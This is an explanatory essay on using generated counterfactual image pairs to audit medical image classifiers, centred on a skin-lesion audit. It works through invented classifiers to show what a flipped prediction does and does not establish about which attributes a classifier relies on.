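# Counterfactual image pairs as evidence about a classifier: what a flipped prediction does and does not show

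## What is a counterfactual pair, and how is one made?

A counterfactual pair consists of two nearly identical images that an image classifier puts in different classes. To make one, someone uses a generative model to alter a photograph just enough to change the classifier's prediction, so at least one of the two images is artificial. Researchers who audit classifiers examine finished systems to find out what drives their predictions, and they make hundreds of these pairs. They list the differences between the two images in each pair and infer which visible properties the classifier uses. Much of this work concerns medical images, where a classifier can be accurate for reasons that no doctor would accept.

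### Scores, thresholds and flips

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a number. Nearly all current medical image classifiers are neural networks, which are long sequences of mathematical functions arranged in layers. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes the usual account, in which early layers respond to edges and colours, later layers to more complex shapes, and the end of the sequence turns these responses into a probability of disease.

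The network learns these patterns from a large set of example images; nobody programs them by hand. Its workings are therefore much harder to understand than those of older systems. Engineers built the M1000 ImageChecker, a mammography aid that US regulators approved in 1998, to detect clusters of at least three bright spots and groups of lines radiating from one point, so its developers could state exactly what would trigger it. What triggers a neural network has sometimes been an unpleasant surprise. DeGrave recounts that some networks for detecting a collapsed lung depended on the chest drain that doctors insert once they know the lung has collapsed.

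The classifier outputs a score. For a skin-lesion classifier, the score typically runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a greater predicted likelihood that the lesion is malignant. The predicted class is "malignant" if the score is above a decision threshold and "benign" if it is below. A flip is a change of the predicted class, which happens when the score crosses the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a move from 0.49 to 0.51 is a flip, but a move from 0.55 to 0.95 is not, although it is twenty times as large.

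*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a May 2023 preprint by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, introduces its audit of five skin-lesion classifiers with a pair of images. (The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, followed in December 2023.) One image is a photograph of a mole that a classifier puts in the malignant class. The other is an altered version of the same photograph that the classifier puts in the benign class. In the altered version, the mole has lighter, more uniform pigment, and the skin around it has fewer brown spots. The pair therefore differs in two attributes, meaning properties of an image that a person can name. Dermatologists treat darker pigment as a warning sign. Brown spots on the surrounding skin may reflect a patient's age or years of sun, but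 no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them, so a developer would want to know if the classifier uses them.

### Why auditors turned to altered images

The standard tool for explaining an image classifier is the saliency map, a picture that colours each region of the original by how strongly it affected the score. One common method of computing the map takes the gradient of the score, which measures how the score would respond to a slight change in each pixel. The other blanks out or blurs parts of the image and records how the score changes.

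A saliency map of the mole photograph would probably highlight the mole. An auditor would learn very little from this, because the darkness of the pigment, the number of colours and the pattern they form all occupy the same pixels. A pink tint over the whole photograph has no particular location to highlight. In the Allen School's news article *More than skin deep*, Su-In Lee, a computer scientist who co-led the audit, says saliency maps are sufficient for many uses but argues that dermatology is different because its attributes overlap and show up as textures and tones.

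Radiologists have the same problem. Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, point out that different diagnoses may affect the same part of the chest and so produce similar maps. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) chose pneumonia as their test case in *GANterfactual* because it shows up in an X-ray mostly as opacity in the lungs, which is a matter of texture. An altered image shows both where the relevant places are and what would have to look different there.

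Both groups tested their altered images on people. Mertes and colleagues found that users without medical training who saw the counterfactual images formed better mental models of a pneumonia classifier, and were more satisfied with the explanation, than those who saw saliency maps from either of two established methods. In Singla and colleagues' experiment with 12 radiology residents, their counterfactual images were the only type of explanation that significantly improved the residents' understanding of the classifier's decision compared with no explanation. These results show how the explanations affect people, but they don't establish what an auditor needs to know, which is whether every visible difference in a pair matters to the classifier.

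### Three demands

The task, as Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) put it in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, is to find the minimal change to an image that would flip the prediction. In practice people ask three things of the altered image: it must look real, it must get the target prediction, and it must stay close to the original. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, write this as an optimisation problem:

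$$x' = \underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \ \text{ and } \ x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the classifier and $y'$ the prediction the auditor wants. The function $d$ measures how far apart two images are, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images, called the data manifold.

Dropping each demand shows why it is needed. Without closeness, a method could return a photograph of a different mole on another patient's arm, which would flip the prediction but also change nearly everything else in the picture. Without realism, the search tends to end in an adversarial perturbation, a change that alters the prediction but is too small or too unstructured for a person to notice. Without the requirement to reach the target prediction, the method could return a realistic altered image that gives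 no flip to explain.

Nobody has a definition of "realistic" that a computer could check, so in practice every method uses a trained network in place of $\mathcal{M}$. Methods also differ in how they keep the altered image close to the original. Zeid and Bender penalise distance from the original directly. DeGrave and colleagues instead require the change to be reversible, so that feeding the altered image back into the generator and asking for the original score gives approximately the original image. They found by trial that they had to relax this requirement considerably before the changes were large enough for a person to see. The size of the differences in a pair therefore depends partly on a setting the auditor chose.

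### Training a generator against a discriminator

The first methods to meet all three demands reasonably well on medical images used generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them apart from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images to pass as real, and after enough rounds its output can look like a photograph.

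Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, adapted this arrangement to explain a classifier, and DeGrave and colleagues used a modified version of it on skin lesions. Their generator receives a photograph together with a target, which is one of ten score ranges running from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. It returns an altered photograph, and three checks follow:

- The discriminator rates how real the altered photograph looks.
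- The classifier under audit scores it, and the training procedure penalises the gap between that score and the middle of the target range.
- The generator tries to turn the altered photograph back into the original, and the procedure penalises whatever it fails to restore.

The training procedure then adjusts the generator to reduce the combined penalty and moves on to the next photographs, for about ten million images in all. The classifier stays fixed throughout, as it must for the result to explain it. After training, an auditor can raise the target from low to high and watch one mole change from a version the classifier scores as clearly benign to one it scores as clearly malignant. This gradual change is the "progressive exaggeration" in the name.

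The middle check ties the images to the classifier. Other GANs can already translate one kind of image into another, such as X-rays with pneumonia into X-rays without it. Mertes and colleagues explain that such a network shows how the two groups of images differ, whether or not the classifier uses those differences. They therefore added the classifier's decision to the requirements for their generator.

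Making pairs this way takes a lot of computing time. DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each of their five classifiers on each of two image collections, and each generator took between a week and a month to train on a single graphics card.

StylEx, a Google method from 2021, also builds on a GAN, and was designed to change one attribute at a time. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe its later use on eye photographs and chest X-rays, where it turned up, among other things, that thicker eyeliner went with lower predicted haemoglobin. (Women wear more make-up and tend to have less haemoglobin.)

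### Steering a diffusion model

Progressive Exaggeration and StylEx are now outdated as technology, but they still matter here because the skin-lesion audit is based on Progressive Exaggeration. From 2022, researchers moved to diffusion models, which tend to produce more realistic and varied images than GANs and are more stable to train.

To train a diffusion model, one adds noise to real images in many small steps until only noise is left, and teaches a neural network to undo a step. Applying the network repeatedly to pure noise then produces a new image. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) make a counterfactual image by adding noise to a photograph of a retina for only half of the steps, so that much of its structure survives, and then removing the noise. At every step of the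 removal, the diffusion model pulls the image towards natural-looking retinas, the classifier's gradient towards the target class, and a distance penalty back towards the original photograph.

The three requirements are the same as before, but they now guide the image while it is being made. Training the diffusion model does not require the classifier, so in principle one diffusion model can be used with many classifiers. Ilanchezian and colleagues report that each image takes a little over a minute to generate. Experts could not tell the generated retinal photographs from real ones, but they identified the generated cross-sectional scans of the retina more often than chance.

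A classifier trained on clean photographs has to guide image generation from half-noised ones, which Oueslati and colleagues regard as a serious weakness. They address it by building the classifier into the generative model, but this helps less when an auditor is testing a classifier that is already on the market. In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) first predict the clean image and then apply the classifier to that prediction.

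The other difficulty is that an ordinary classifier's gradients can produce changes that almost no one would see. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore mixed in the gradients of a second classifier trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, and Zeid and Bender steer with a smoothed copy of the classifier. In both designs, some of the steering comes from a network other than the one under audit, so a flip must be confirmed with the original classifier.

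The newest methods try to avoid training a generator for each task. Zeid and Bender work within large image generators already trained on broad collections of pictures, and reach resolutions of up to 1024 by 1024 pixels. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained for many uses, and do not train it further. The model turns the photograph into a list of numbers. The researchers shift that list in one direction, ideally one that corresponds to a single attribute, and a diffusion model turns the result into an image. Because this takes one calculation instead of a long search, they report that it is up to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods. In one demonstration, on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, a shift along the direction for rail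 tracks flipped the prediction in 40 confirmed cases.

### One-sided and two-sided pairs

An auditor also has to choose what to compare the altered image with. The obvious choice is the original, which gives a one-sided pair. For example, Singla and colleagues show a real chest X-ray that their classifier labels positive for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, beside an altered version that it labels negative. The altered version lacks the meniscus, the curved upper edge of the fluid.

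DeGrave and colleagues prefer two-sided pairs. They make two altered versions of the same photograph, one pushed towards benign and the other towards malignant, and compare these with each other instead of with the original. They do this because a generator may add the same unintended change to every image it produces. Suppose it blurs fine hairs. In a one-sided pair, the hairs would be crisp in the real photograph and blurred in the altered one, and an auditor might conclude that hair affects the classifier. In a two-sided pair, the hairs would be blurred in both images, so the auditor would see no difference in them. This only helps with changes that the generator makes equally in both directions. The hairs would still differ if it blurred them only when pushing the image towards malignant.

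### The inference

The benign version of the mole has lighter, more uniform pigment and fewer brown spots. DeGrave and colleagues hold that an auditor may infer from such a pair that the classifier uses darker pigment and brown spots on the surrounding skin to make its prediction. But they say the auditor must first ensure that "all differences in the counterfactual push the AI device's predictions in the desired direction", which here means towards benign.

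## What follows from one flipped prediction?

Without that assurance, a flip shows only that, on this image, the differences between the two versions were together enough to move the score across the threshold. Working out how much each difference contributed requires more evidence. In the mole pair, the change in score may come entirely from the lighter pigment, entirely from the missing spots, or partly from each. Differences that the auditor overlooked or had no name for may also have contributed.

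In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) treat an explanation as a set of attribute values. They define an explanation as weakly valid if putting those values into the original input changes its class, even if some of the values don't contribute to the change. It is strongly valid if every possible input containing those values falls outside the original class. They conclude that nearly all existing methods produce a type of "local sufficient reason", meaning a set of changes that is enough to alter the class of one particular input.

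If the first image is turned into the second one change at a time, at least one change must move the score, because the two images have different scores. So a flip shows that at least one of the differences matters, though it may matter only in combination with others, and the flip doesn't show which one it is.

### One change at a time

An auditor wants to establish reliance. A classifier relies on an attribute if changing that attribute alone changes the classifier's score on at least some images of the kind considered.

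The definition descends from the method of difference, a rule for finding causes that John Stuart Mill published in 1843. Mill compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one. If a phenomenon occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is its effect, its cause or an indispensable part of its cause. For example, if a bird suffocates when moved straight from its cage into carbonic acid gas, we can attribute its death to the gas because nothing else has changed. Mill thought that such pairs rarely occur in nature, but that an experimenter can make them by introducing one definite change into a familiar situation. He noted that the effect might still come from the means of making the change rather than from the change itself.

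A counterfactual pair shows the same mole on the same skin with and without a deliberate alteration, but a generator usually alters several things at once. Mill's rule, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance, still applies if the auditor treats all the alterations as a single circumstance. The conclusion is then about all of them together.

The philosopher James Woodward and others have since made the idea more exact. On their interventionist account, one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. The difficulty lies in saying what counts as an intervention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions. For an image attribute and a classifier score, they come to this:

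- The intervention alone sets the attribute, overriding whatever normally determines it.
- It doesn't affect the score by any route that bypasses the attribute.
- It doesn't itself result from something that affects the score by another route.
- It leaves the other causes of the score as they were.

The entry illustrates a breach of the second condition with a drug that has no effect of its own. Patients who take it recover faster because of the placebo effect, so taking the drug is correlated with recovery but doesn't cause it. Similarly, if a generator darkens a mole and also sharpens the photograph, the sharpening may be what flips the prediction.

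With a proper intervention, the effect of an attribute $A$ is a difference between two scores:

$$f(A = \text{present},\, B) - f(A = \text{absent},\, B)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $B$ is everything else in the image. The classifier relies on $A$ if this difference is nonzero for at least some $B$ of the relevant kind. The formula includes $B$ because the size of an effect can depend on what else is present. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) makes the related demand that explanations in general should also mention the variables assumed to be safe from intervention.

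Comparing real photographs would not be a substitute, because attributes tend to occur together in them. If doctors tend to lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them, photographs with rulers would get higher scores on average, even from a classifier whose output doesn't depend on the ruler. The encyclopedia's example is a barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms because air pressure affects both, even though moving the dial by hand doesn't cause a storm.

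"Counterfactual" can mean an image in which only one chosen attribute differs, or an image with the smallest change that flips the prediction. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) distinguishes the two. It uses the one-attribute version to test a classifier that rates faces as attractive or not, and finds the classifier biased with respect to pale skin but not wearing a necklace. Auditors in cases like the skin-lesion one start from the flip and have to work back to the attributes.

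Even when auditors change only one attribute, they must decide what stays constant. Dash and colleagues also change whatever the attribute affects, so if age influences grey hair in their causal model, making a face older also makes its hair greyer. The score then reflects the total effect of age, whereas reliance is about the direct effect. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses brown spots should change the spots and keep the patient's apparent age the same.

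### When one change is really several

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show that an intervention on a whole can reveal little about its parts. In their invented example, total cholesterol consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A researcher can bring the total to a medium level with high LDL and low HDL, which makes the probability of heart disease 0.8, or with low LDL and high HDL, which makes it 0.1. A randomised trial of one cholesterol drug would produce a single figure, and researchers couldn't tell from the trial that another drug that produced the same total might have the opposite effect.

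An auditor who asks a generator for a more malignant version of a mole has a similar problem. Many combinations of attributes could reach the target score, and the auditor can't tell from the score alone that one attribute lowered it.

The same problem can arise within a single attribute. "Darker pigment" might mean a darker centre, a darker rim or an even darkening of the whole mole, and a classifier could respond differently to each. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. By that standard, an auditor should specify which kind of darkening produced the result.

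### A classifier with four attributes

An invented classifier lets us check an auditor's conclusions against the truth. It takes four attributes as input, each present (1) or absent (0): dark pigment in the mole, brown spots on the surrounding skin, hair, and a ruler in the picture.

$$\text{log-odds} = -1 + 2(\text{dark}) + 1(\text{spots}) - 0.5(\text{hair}) + 0(\text{ruler})$$

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability $p$, with $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\text{log-odds}})$. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and the probability rises as the log-odds rise. Dark pigment and spots therefore raise the predicted probability of malignancy, hair lowers it, and the ruler has no effect.

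Suppose a generator turns an image with none of these attributes into one with all four. The score rises from 0.27 to 0.82, crossing the threshold of 0.5, so the prediction flips from benign to malignant. An auditor who lists all four differences as signs of malignancy is right about two of them. The ruler is an idle difference, because it has no effect on the score. Hair is an opposing difference, because it appears in the image classified as malignant but moves the score towards benign. The pair breaks the condition that DeGrave and colleagues set, and nobody could tell this by looking at the two images.

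The auditor can find it by starting from the malignant image, restoring one attribute at a time to its state in the benign image, and scoring each result.

| Attribute removed from the malignant image | Score | Change in score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | – | Malignant |
| Dark pigment | 0.38 | −0.44 | Benign |
| Brown spots | 0.62 | −0.20 | Malignant |
| Hair | 0.88 | +0.06 | Malignant |
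| Ruler | 0.82 | 0 | Malignant |

These four tests correct both mistakes. (They would not be enough for a classifier whose attributes work only in combination, which is why *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) tests subsets of attributes as well as single ones.)

The last two columns of the table support different conclusions. Removing the spots lowers the score by 0.20, but only removing the dark pigment undoes the flip. An auditor who recorded only the predicted class would therefore miss the effect of the spots and conclude that the classifier uses only pigment. With this threshold, the predicted class depends on pigment alone, because all eight combinations with dark pigment score at least 0.62 and none of the eight without it scores above 0.50. Spots and hair affect the score of every image but can never flip a prediction on their own.

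The result also depends on the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, removing the spots does undo the flip, because 0.62 now counts as benign, even though the classifier's formula hasn't changed. For a similar reason, DeGrave and colleagues compared the accuracy of their five classifiers using a measure that doesn't depend on any one threshold, to keep the developers' calibration choices out of the comparison.

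Some published measures nevertheless count flips. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures how necessary an attribute's value is by letting only that attribute change and recording how often the prediction flips. For the malignant image above, dark pigment would get the maximum score and brown spots would get zero, as would the ruler.

Removing the spots from the malignant image lowers the score by 0.20, and adding them to the benign image raises it by 0.23, but the log-odds change by exactly 1 both times. The same change in log-odds moves a probability less when the probability is near 0 or 1, so an attribute can seem weaker on an image whose score is already extreme. An auditor can avoid this by converting the scores to log-odds before comparing effects across images.

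### A ladder of claims

People draw conclusions of very different strength from counterfactual pairs. For brown spots, the claims form a ladder:

1. Some difference between these two images matters.
2. Brown spots matter on this image.
3. Brown spots matter across a population of images.
4. Brown spots explain errors that the classifier makes in use.
5. The network computes its score by detecting brown spots.

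A flipped prediction shows only that some difference between the two images matters. To show that the spots matter on this image, an auditor needs either a version in which only the spots have changed or a guarantee that every difference in the pair moves the score in the same direction.

A claim about a population requires the same test on a sample of images that resembles the population, because an attribute can affect the prediction for one input and have no effect for another. Amgoud and Cooper's running example is a classifier that chooses an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On hot days it chooses the beach whatever the friend likes, but on mild days it chooses the mountain for a climber and the cinema for a reader. Someone who tested it only on hot days would wrongly conclude that the friend's preference never matters.

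Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, put numbers on population claims with two probabilities. Necessity is the probability that an image which has the attribute and gets the positive prediction would lose that prediction without the attribute. Sufficiency is the probability that an image which lacks the attribute and gets the negative prediction would become positive if it had the attribute. In their notation, $a$ and $\hat{a}$ mean that the attribute is present or absent, $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the positive and negative predictions, and the arrow marks an intervention:

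$$\text{NEC} = P(\hat{y}_{A \leftarrow \hat{a}} \mid a, y) \qquad \text{SUF} = P(y_{A \leftarrow a} \mid \hat{a}, \hat{y})$$

Both measures depend on flips, so in the four-attribute classifier with a threshold of 0.5, brown spots would get zero on both in any population, although adding them raises every image's score by 0.15 to 0.23. A second, practical difficulty is that when Alipour and colleagues edit one attribute of a face, some others change with it. They consider this an advantage because it keeps the faces realistic, but it makes the result weaker evidence about the edited attribute alone.

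To explain a classifier's errors, an auditor needs the correct diagnosis, which a counterfactual pair doesn't contain. An auditor can make a pair from any image, whether the classifier got it right or wrong. DeGrave and colleagues show a benign lesion that Scanoma, one of two smartphone apps in their audit, classed as malignant, and they attribute the error partly to a lack of prominent grooves in the surrounding skin. That explanation is reasonable for this one image if adding grooves alone would lower its score. It doesn't show how much harm the app's reliance on grooves does in use, since the same reliance may help it reach the right answer for other patients. To find out, an auditor would have to change the grooves on many images with known diagnoses and count how many wrong predictions became right and how many right ones became wrong. An attribute can also influence scores without causing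 any errors. In the invented classifier, brown spots never change a prediction on their own at a threshold of 0.5, so they can't cause an error at that threshold.

No amount of input-output evidence can establish the claim about how the network computes. Someone could replace the formula above with a table of its 16 possible results. The table would return the same score for every input without adding anything or using a weight for spots.

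The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with two systems of equations. Both contain $Y = aX + U$. They differ in the equation for $Z$:

$$Z = bX + cY + V \qquad \text{or} \qquad Z = dX + W$$

The second version comes from substituting the expression for $Y$ into the first, so $d = b + ac$ and $W = cU + V$. To apply this to a classifier, let $X$ be an attribute of the image, $Y$ the activity of a unit in the middle of the network, and $Z$ the output, with $U$, $V$ and $W$ standing for other influences. The unit responds to the attribute in both systems, but it influences the output only in the first. Changing $X$ by 1 changes $Z$ by $d$ in both systems, so an auditor who only alters images can't tell them apart. Setting $Y$ directly inside the network would change $Z$ in the first system (as long as $c$ isn't zero) but not in the second.

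DeGrave and colleagues altered images and recorded scores, yet they refer to "reasoning processes" throughout their preprint. They use the phrase to mean that certain attributes sway the prediction towards benign or malignant, and say their analysis gives the typical direction of each attribute's effect and a rough idea of its extent. They add that they don't attempt a complete picture of the decision boundary, and that their findings apply to realistic photographs of skin. In this sense, a claim about "reasoning processes" is a claim about a population of images, which this kind of evidence can in principle support. Their statement that the study offers "mechanistic" insights into why such classifiers do worse on darker skin is harder to defend. They base it on the dermatologists often noting darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions, but this observation about images and scores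 is compatible with many different mechanisms inside the network.

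## When can every difference in a pair be counted as something the classifier uses?

DeGrave and colleagues require every difference in a pair to move the prediction in the desired direction, but they don't specify what the rest of the image contains when it does. Brown spots might raise a classifier's score on a dark mole and have no effect on a pale one. This didn't matter for the four-attribute classifier, because each attribute added a fixed amount to the log-odds regardless of the others. Neural networks are rarely that simple, so a usable version of the condition has to cover combinations of attributes.

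### The one-direction condition

Suppose the benign and malignant images in a pair differ in $k$ ways, which form the set $D$. For any subset $S$ of $D$, let $x_S$ be the benign image with only the differences in $S$ changed to their malignant state. The empty set gives the original benign image, and $D$ gives the malignant one. Every other subset gives a hybrid, which the auditor would have to make specially.

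With $f$ as the classifier's score for malignancy, the pair meets the one-direction condition if, for every difference $i$,

$$f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) \ge f(x_S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}$$

$$f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) > f(x_S) \quad \text{for at least one such } S$$

In words, adding a difference to any combination of the others never lowers the score, and it raises the score for at least one combination. Whether this condition holds does not depend on where the developer sets the decision threshold, because the threshold appears in neither line. It also does not depend on whether the score is expressed as a probability or as log-odds.

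An auditor whose pair meets the condition can claim that the classifier uses each difference on the list and treats it as a sign of malignancy. If a difference is idle, like the ruler in the four-attribute classifier, the auditor is wrong to say the classifier uses it. If a difference is opposing, like hair, the classifier does use it, and the auditor is wrong only about the direction.

Getting the direction of a feature's effect wrong can be more dangerous than wrongly believing that the feature matters. A developer who wrongly believes that rulers matter wastes some effort removing them from the training images. But if the developer wrongly believes that hair raises the score, they will expect false alarms on hairy skin, when the actual risk is that hair lowers a melanoma's score enough for the classifier to miss it.

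### Attributes that depend on each other

Three more invented classifiers show why the condition has to mention combinations. One of them responds to dark pigment and brown spots only when both are present:

$$\text{log-odds} = -2 + 4(\text{dark} \times \text{spots})$$

Another responds fully to either of them and gains nothing from having both:

$$\text{log-odds} = -2 + 4(\text{dark} + \text{spots} - \text{dark} \times \text{spots})$$

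In the last, hair changes its effect depending on the pigment:

$$\text{log-odds} = -1 + 3(\text{dark}) + 1(\text{hair}) - 2(\text{dark} \times \text{hair})$$

The table gives the score for each combination. The other attribute is brown spots in the AND and OR columns, and hair in the last column.

| Attributes present | AND | OR | Sign change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Dark pigment only | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
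| The other attribute only | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

In all three cases, a pair that goes from neither attribute to both flips the prediction at a threshold of 0.5. With the AND classifier, adding only dark pigment or only spots to the benign image changes nothing, so an auditor who tried only these two edits would call both differences unused. However, removing either one from the malignant image drops the score from 0.88 to 0.12. With the OR classifier, adding either attribute flips the benign image, but removing just one from the malignant image changes nothing. Both pairs meet the one-direction condition, so the auditor would be right to list pigment and spots as attributes the classifier uses.

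Real networks combine evidence in both ways. In an example from *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), patches showing a dog's nose, tongue and cheek together form a snout and push the score towards "dog", and covering any one of them removes that effect. According to *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), a well-trained network usually contains both AND and OR interactions, and swapping the meanings of "present" and "absent" turns an OR into an AND. This evidence comes from covering parts of the input, which is cruder than changing an attribute such as pigment, but there is little reason to expect attributes to combine more simply than patches do.

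The sign-change classifier does not meet the condition. Hair raises the score from 0.27 to 0.50 on a pale mole but lowers it from 0.88 to 0.73 on a dark one. The classifier uses hair, but the direction of the effect depends on how dark the mole is, so an auditor who has to label each feature "benign or malignant" cannot label hair correctly.

Something like this may happen in practice. DeGrave and colleagues found that hair was typically associated with the benign versions of dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying skin scope, but could be associated with the malignant versions of ordinary clinical photographs. The effect of hair may depend on the kind of image. But the pattern also varies between classifiers, and each image collection had its own generators, so we can't tell from the counts alone.

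### Building the condition into training

DeGrave and colleagues tried to train their generators to change only what the classifier uses. They changed the discriminator so that it no longer compared altered images only with real images from the target score range, a comparison that had rewarded the generator for making irrelevant changes. They conclude that, unlike earlier methods, theirs lets an auditor infer that each attribute that differs in a pair is "indeed important" for the prediction.

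The training penalties don't support so strong a conclusion, because none of them assesses each difference separately. The classifier's penalty depends on the score of the finished image. If darker pigment raises that score a lot and added hair lowers it a little, the image can still reach its target, and the hair adds nothing to the penalty. An opposing change can even reduce the penalty, because the target is the middle of a score range, and a change that lowers the score can correct an image that has overshot 0.95.

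The reconstruction penalty also doesn't reliably remove changes that the classifier ignores, because any change the generator can fully undo adds nothing to the penalty.

Training also lowers the average penalty, which can be low even if some pairs contain differences that don't affect the classifier's output or that push it the other way. DeGrave and colleagues discarded pairs whose two images fell on the same side of the threshold, but that check, too, covers only the combined effect of all the differences. Training therefore pushes the generator toward meeting the condition but doesn't guarantee that a particular pair meets it.

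### Testing one difference at a time

Alternatively, an auditor can test each difference by adding it alone to the benign image and removing it alone from the malignant image. This takes about $2k$ edited images for $k$ differences.

Both tests are needed because each misses a case. Adding one difference alone misses an AND, where the classifier responds only to several differences together, and removing one alone misses an OR, where any one of them is enough. Using both tests also shows the sign change. Adding hair to the benign image raises the score, and so does removing it from the malignant image, so the direction of hair's effect depends on the rest of the image.

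If a pair has no more than three differences, the two original images and the edits that change one difference in either of them cover every possible combination. If the only differences are pigment and spots, for example, adding pigment to the benign image gives the same picture as removing spots from the malignant one, so two edits are enough. With three differences, the six edits and the two originals cover all eight combinations. The auditor can then check the whole condition by comparing the edited images with each other as well as with the originals. With four or more differences, these tests miss some combinations. They cover 10 of 16 for four differences and 22 of 1,024 for ten.

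*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a small logical rule to show what can go unnoticed in those gaps. Adapted to moles, the rule might be to predict "malignant" if the mole has dark pigment and also has either brown spots or both an uneven border and several colours. Suppose the benign image has none of these attributes and the malignant image has all of them plus a ruler.

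Adding any one of the five attributes to the benign image leaves the prediction benign. Removing any one from the malignant image changes the prediction only when that attribute is dark pigment. Without the spots, the border and colours still satisfy the rule, and without the border or the colours, the spots satisfy it. One-at-a-time tests would therefore detect only one of the four attributes the rule uses, and would put spots, border and colours in the same category as the ruler, which the rule does not use. But in a mole with dark pigment and no spots, removing the uneven border does change the prediction.

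The necessity and sufficiency probabilities that Alipour and colleagues calculate measure the effects of removing and adding a feature across a population of images. Using a population helps when the classifier requires two features together, because some images may already contain the other one. With the AND classifier, adding dark pigment has no effect on an image without spots, but it flips the prediction for any image that already has them. The sufficiency of dark pigment is therefore above zero if the population includes images with spots but no dark pigment.

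Alipour and colleagues checked their scores on a simple model of facial attractiveness whose coefficients they knew. Using 200 generated faces, they found that the scores largely agreed with the coefficients. That model adds up the effects of its attributes, as the four-attribute classifier does, so the check doesn't show how well the scores work when attributes interact.

### Testing every combination

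Scoring all $2^k$ combinations settles the question for that pair, but four differences need 16 images, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) note in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that the importance of an attribute can depend on the order in which one removes attributes. Comparing all subsets would deal with this, they add, but is intractable when there are many attributes. Researchers therefore usually test a sample of combinations, which can reveal a violation of the one-direction condition but can't rule one out.

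Even a complete test produces far more results than anyone wants to read. The usual summary is the Shapley value, which economists devised to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its members. Imagine introducing the differences in some order and noting how far the score moves as each arrives. The Shapley value of a difference is its average movement over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{k}\binom{k-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\right]$$

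The values for all the differences add up to the gap between the two images' scores. For the logical rule above, which outputs 1 for malignant and 0 for benign, Albini and colleagues obtain 7/12 for the attribute that stands here for dark pigment, 3/12 for spots, 1/12 each for border and colours, and 0 for the ruler. These values correctly separate the four attributes the rule uses from the one it ignores. Counting the differences would instead give all five, including the ruler, an equal share.

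Averages also lose information. Pigment and spots each get a Shapley value of 0.38 in both the AND classifier and the OR classifier, so an auditor can't tell from these values whether a classifier requires both attributes or whether either one is enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make this objection using the example of a refused loan. The applicant might learn from importance weights that income and loan size mattered most, but still wouldn't know whether changing one of them, or even both, would get the loan approved.

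The problem is worse for the sign-change classifier. In log-odds, hair contributes +1 when it is added before the dark pigment and −1 when it is added after, so its Shapley value is zero, the same as a ruler's. In probabilities, the contributions are +0.23 and −0.15, which average to +0.04, so hair looks like a weak sign of malignancy. Neither value shows that hair moves the score substantially in both directions.

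A nonzero Shapley value proves that the classifier uses a difference, because at least one of the score changes in the average must be nonzero. A value of zero can hide positive and negative changes that cancel, so it proves that the difference is unused only if the difference never lowers the score. An auditor should therefore check for score changes of opposite sign before averaging them.

One could instead require every difference in a pair to be necessary for the flip. Albini and colleagues call such a counterfactual maximally sparse, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition of an explanation. Albini and colleagues prove that under this requirement, counting the differences gives the same results as computing Shapley values for the predicted class.

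They also show that the demand makes a large practical difference. They took counterfactuals for three sets of loan and census records and removed every change that the flip didn't need. The importance rankings obtained by counting changes before and after the removal had rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.77, where 1 means an identical order. Their counterfactuals were groups of similar records with a different prediction, and nobody had tried to keep these free of irrelevant differences, so pairs from a well-trained image generator may contain fewer. Still, the result is a reason not to treat raw counts of changes as a measure of what the classifier uses.

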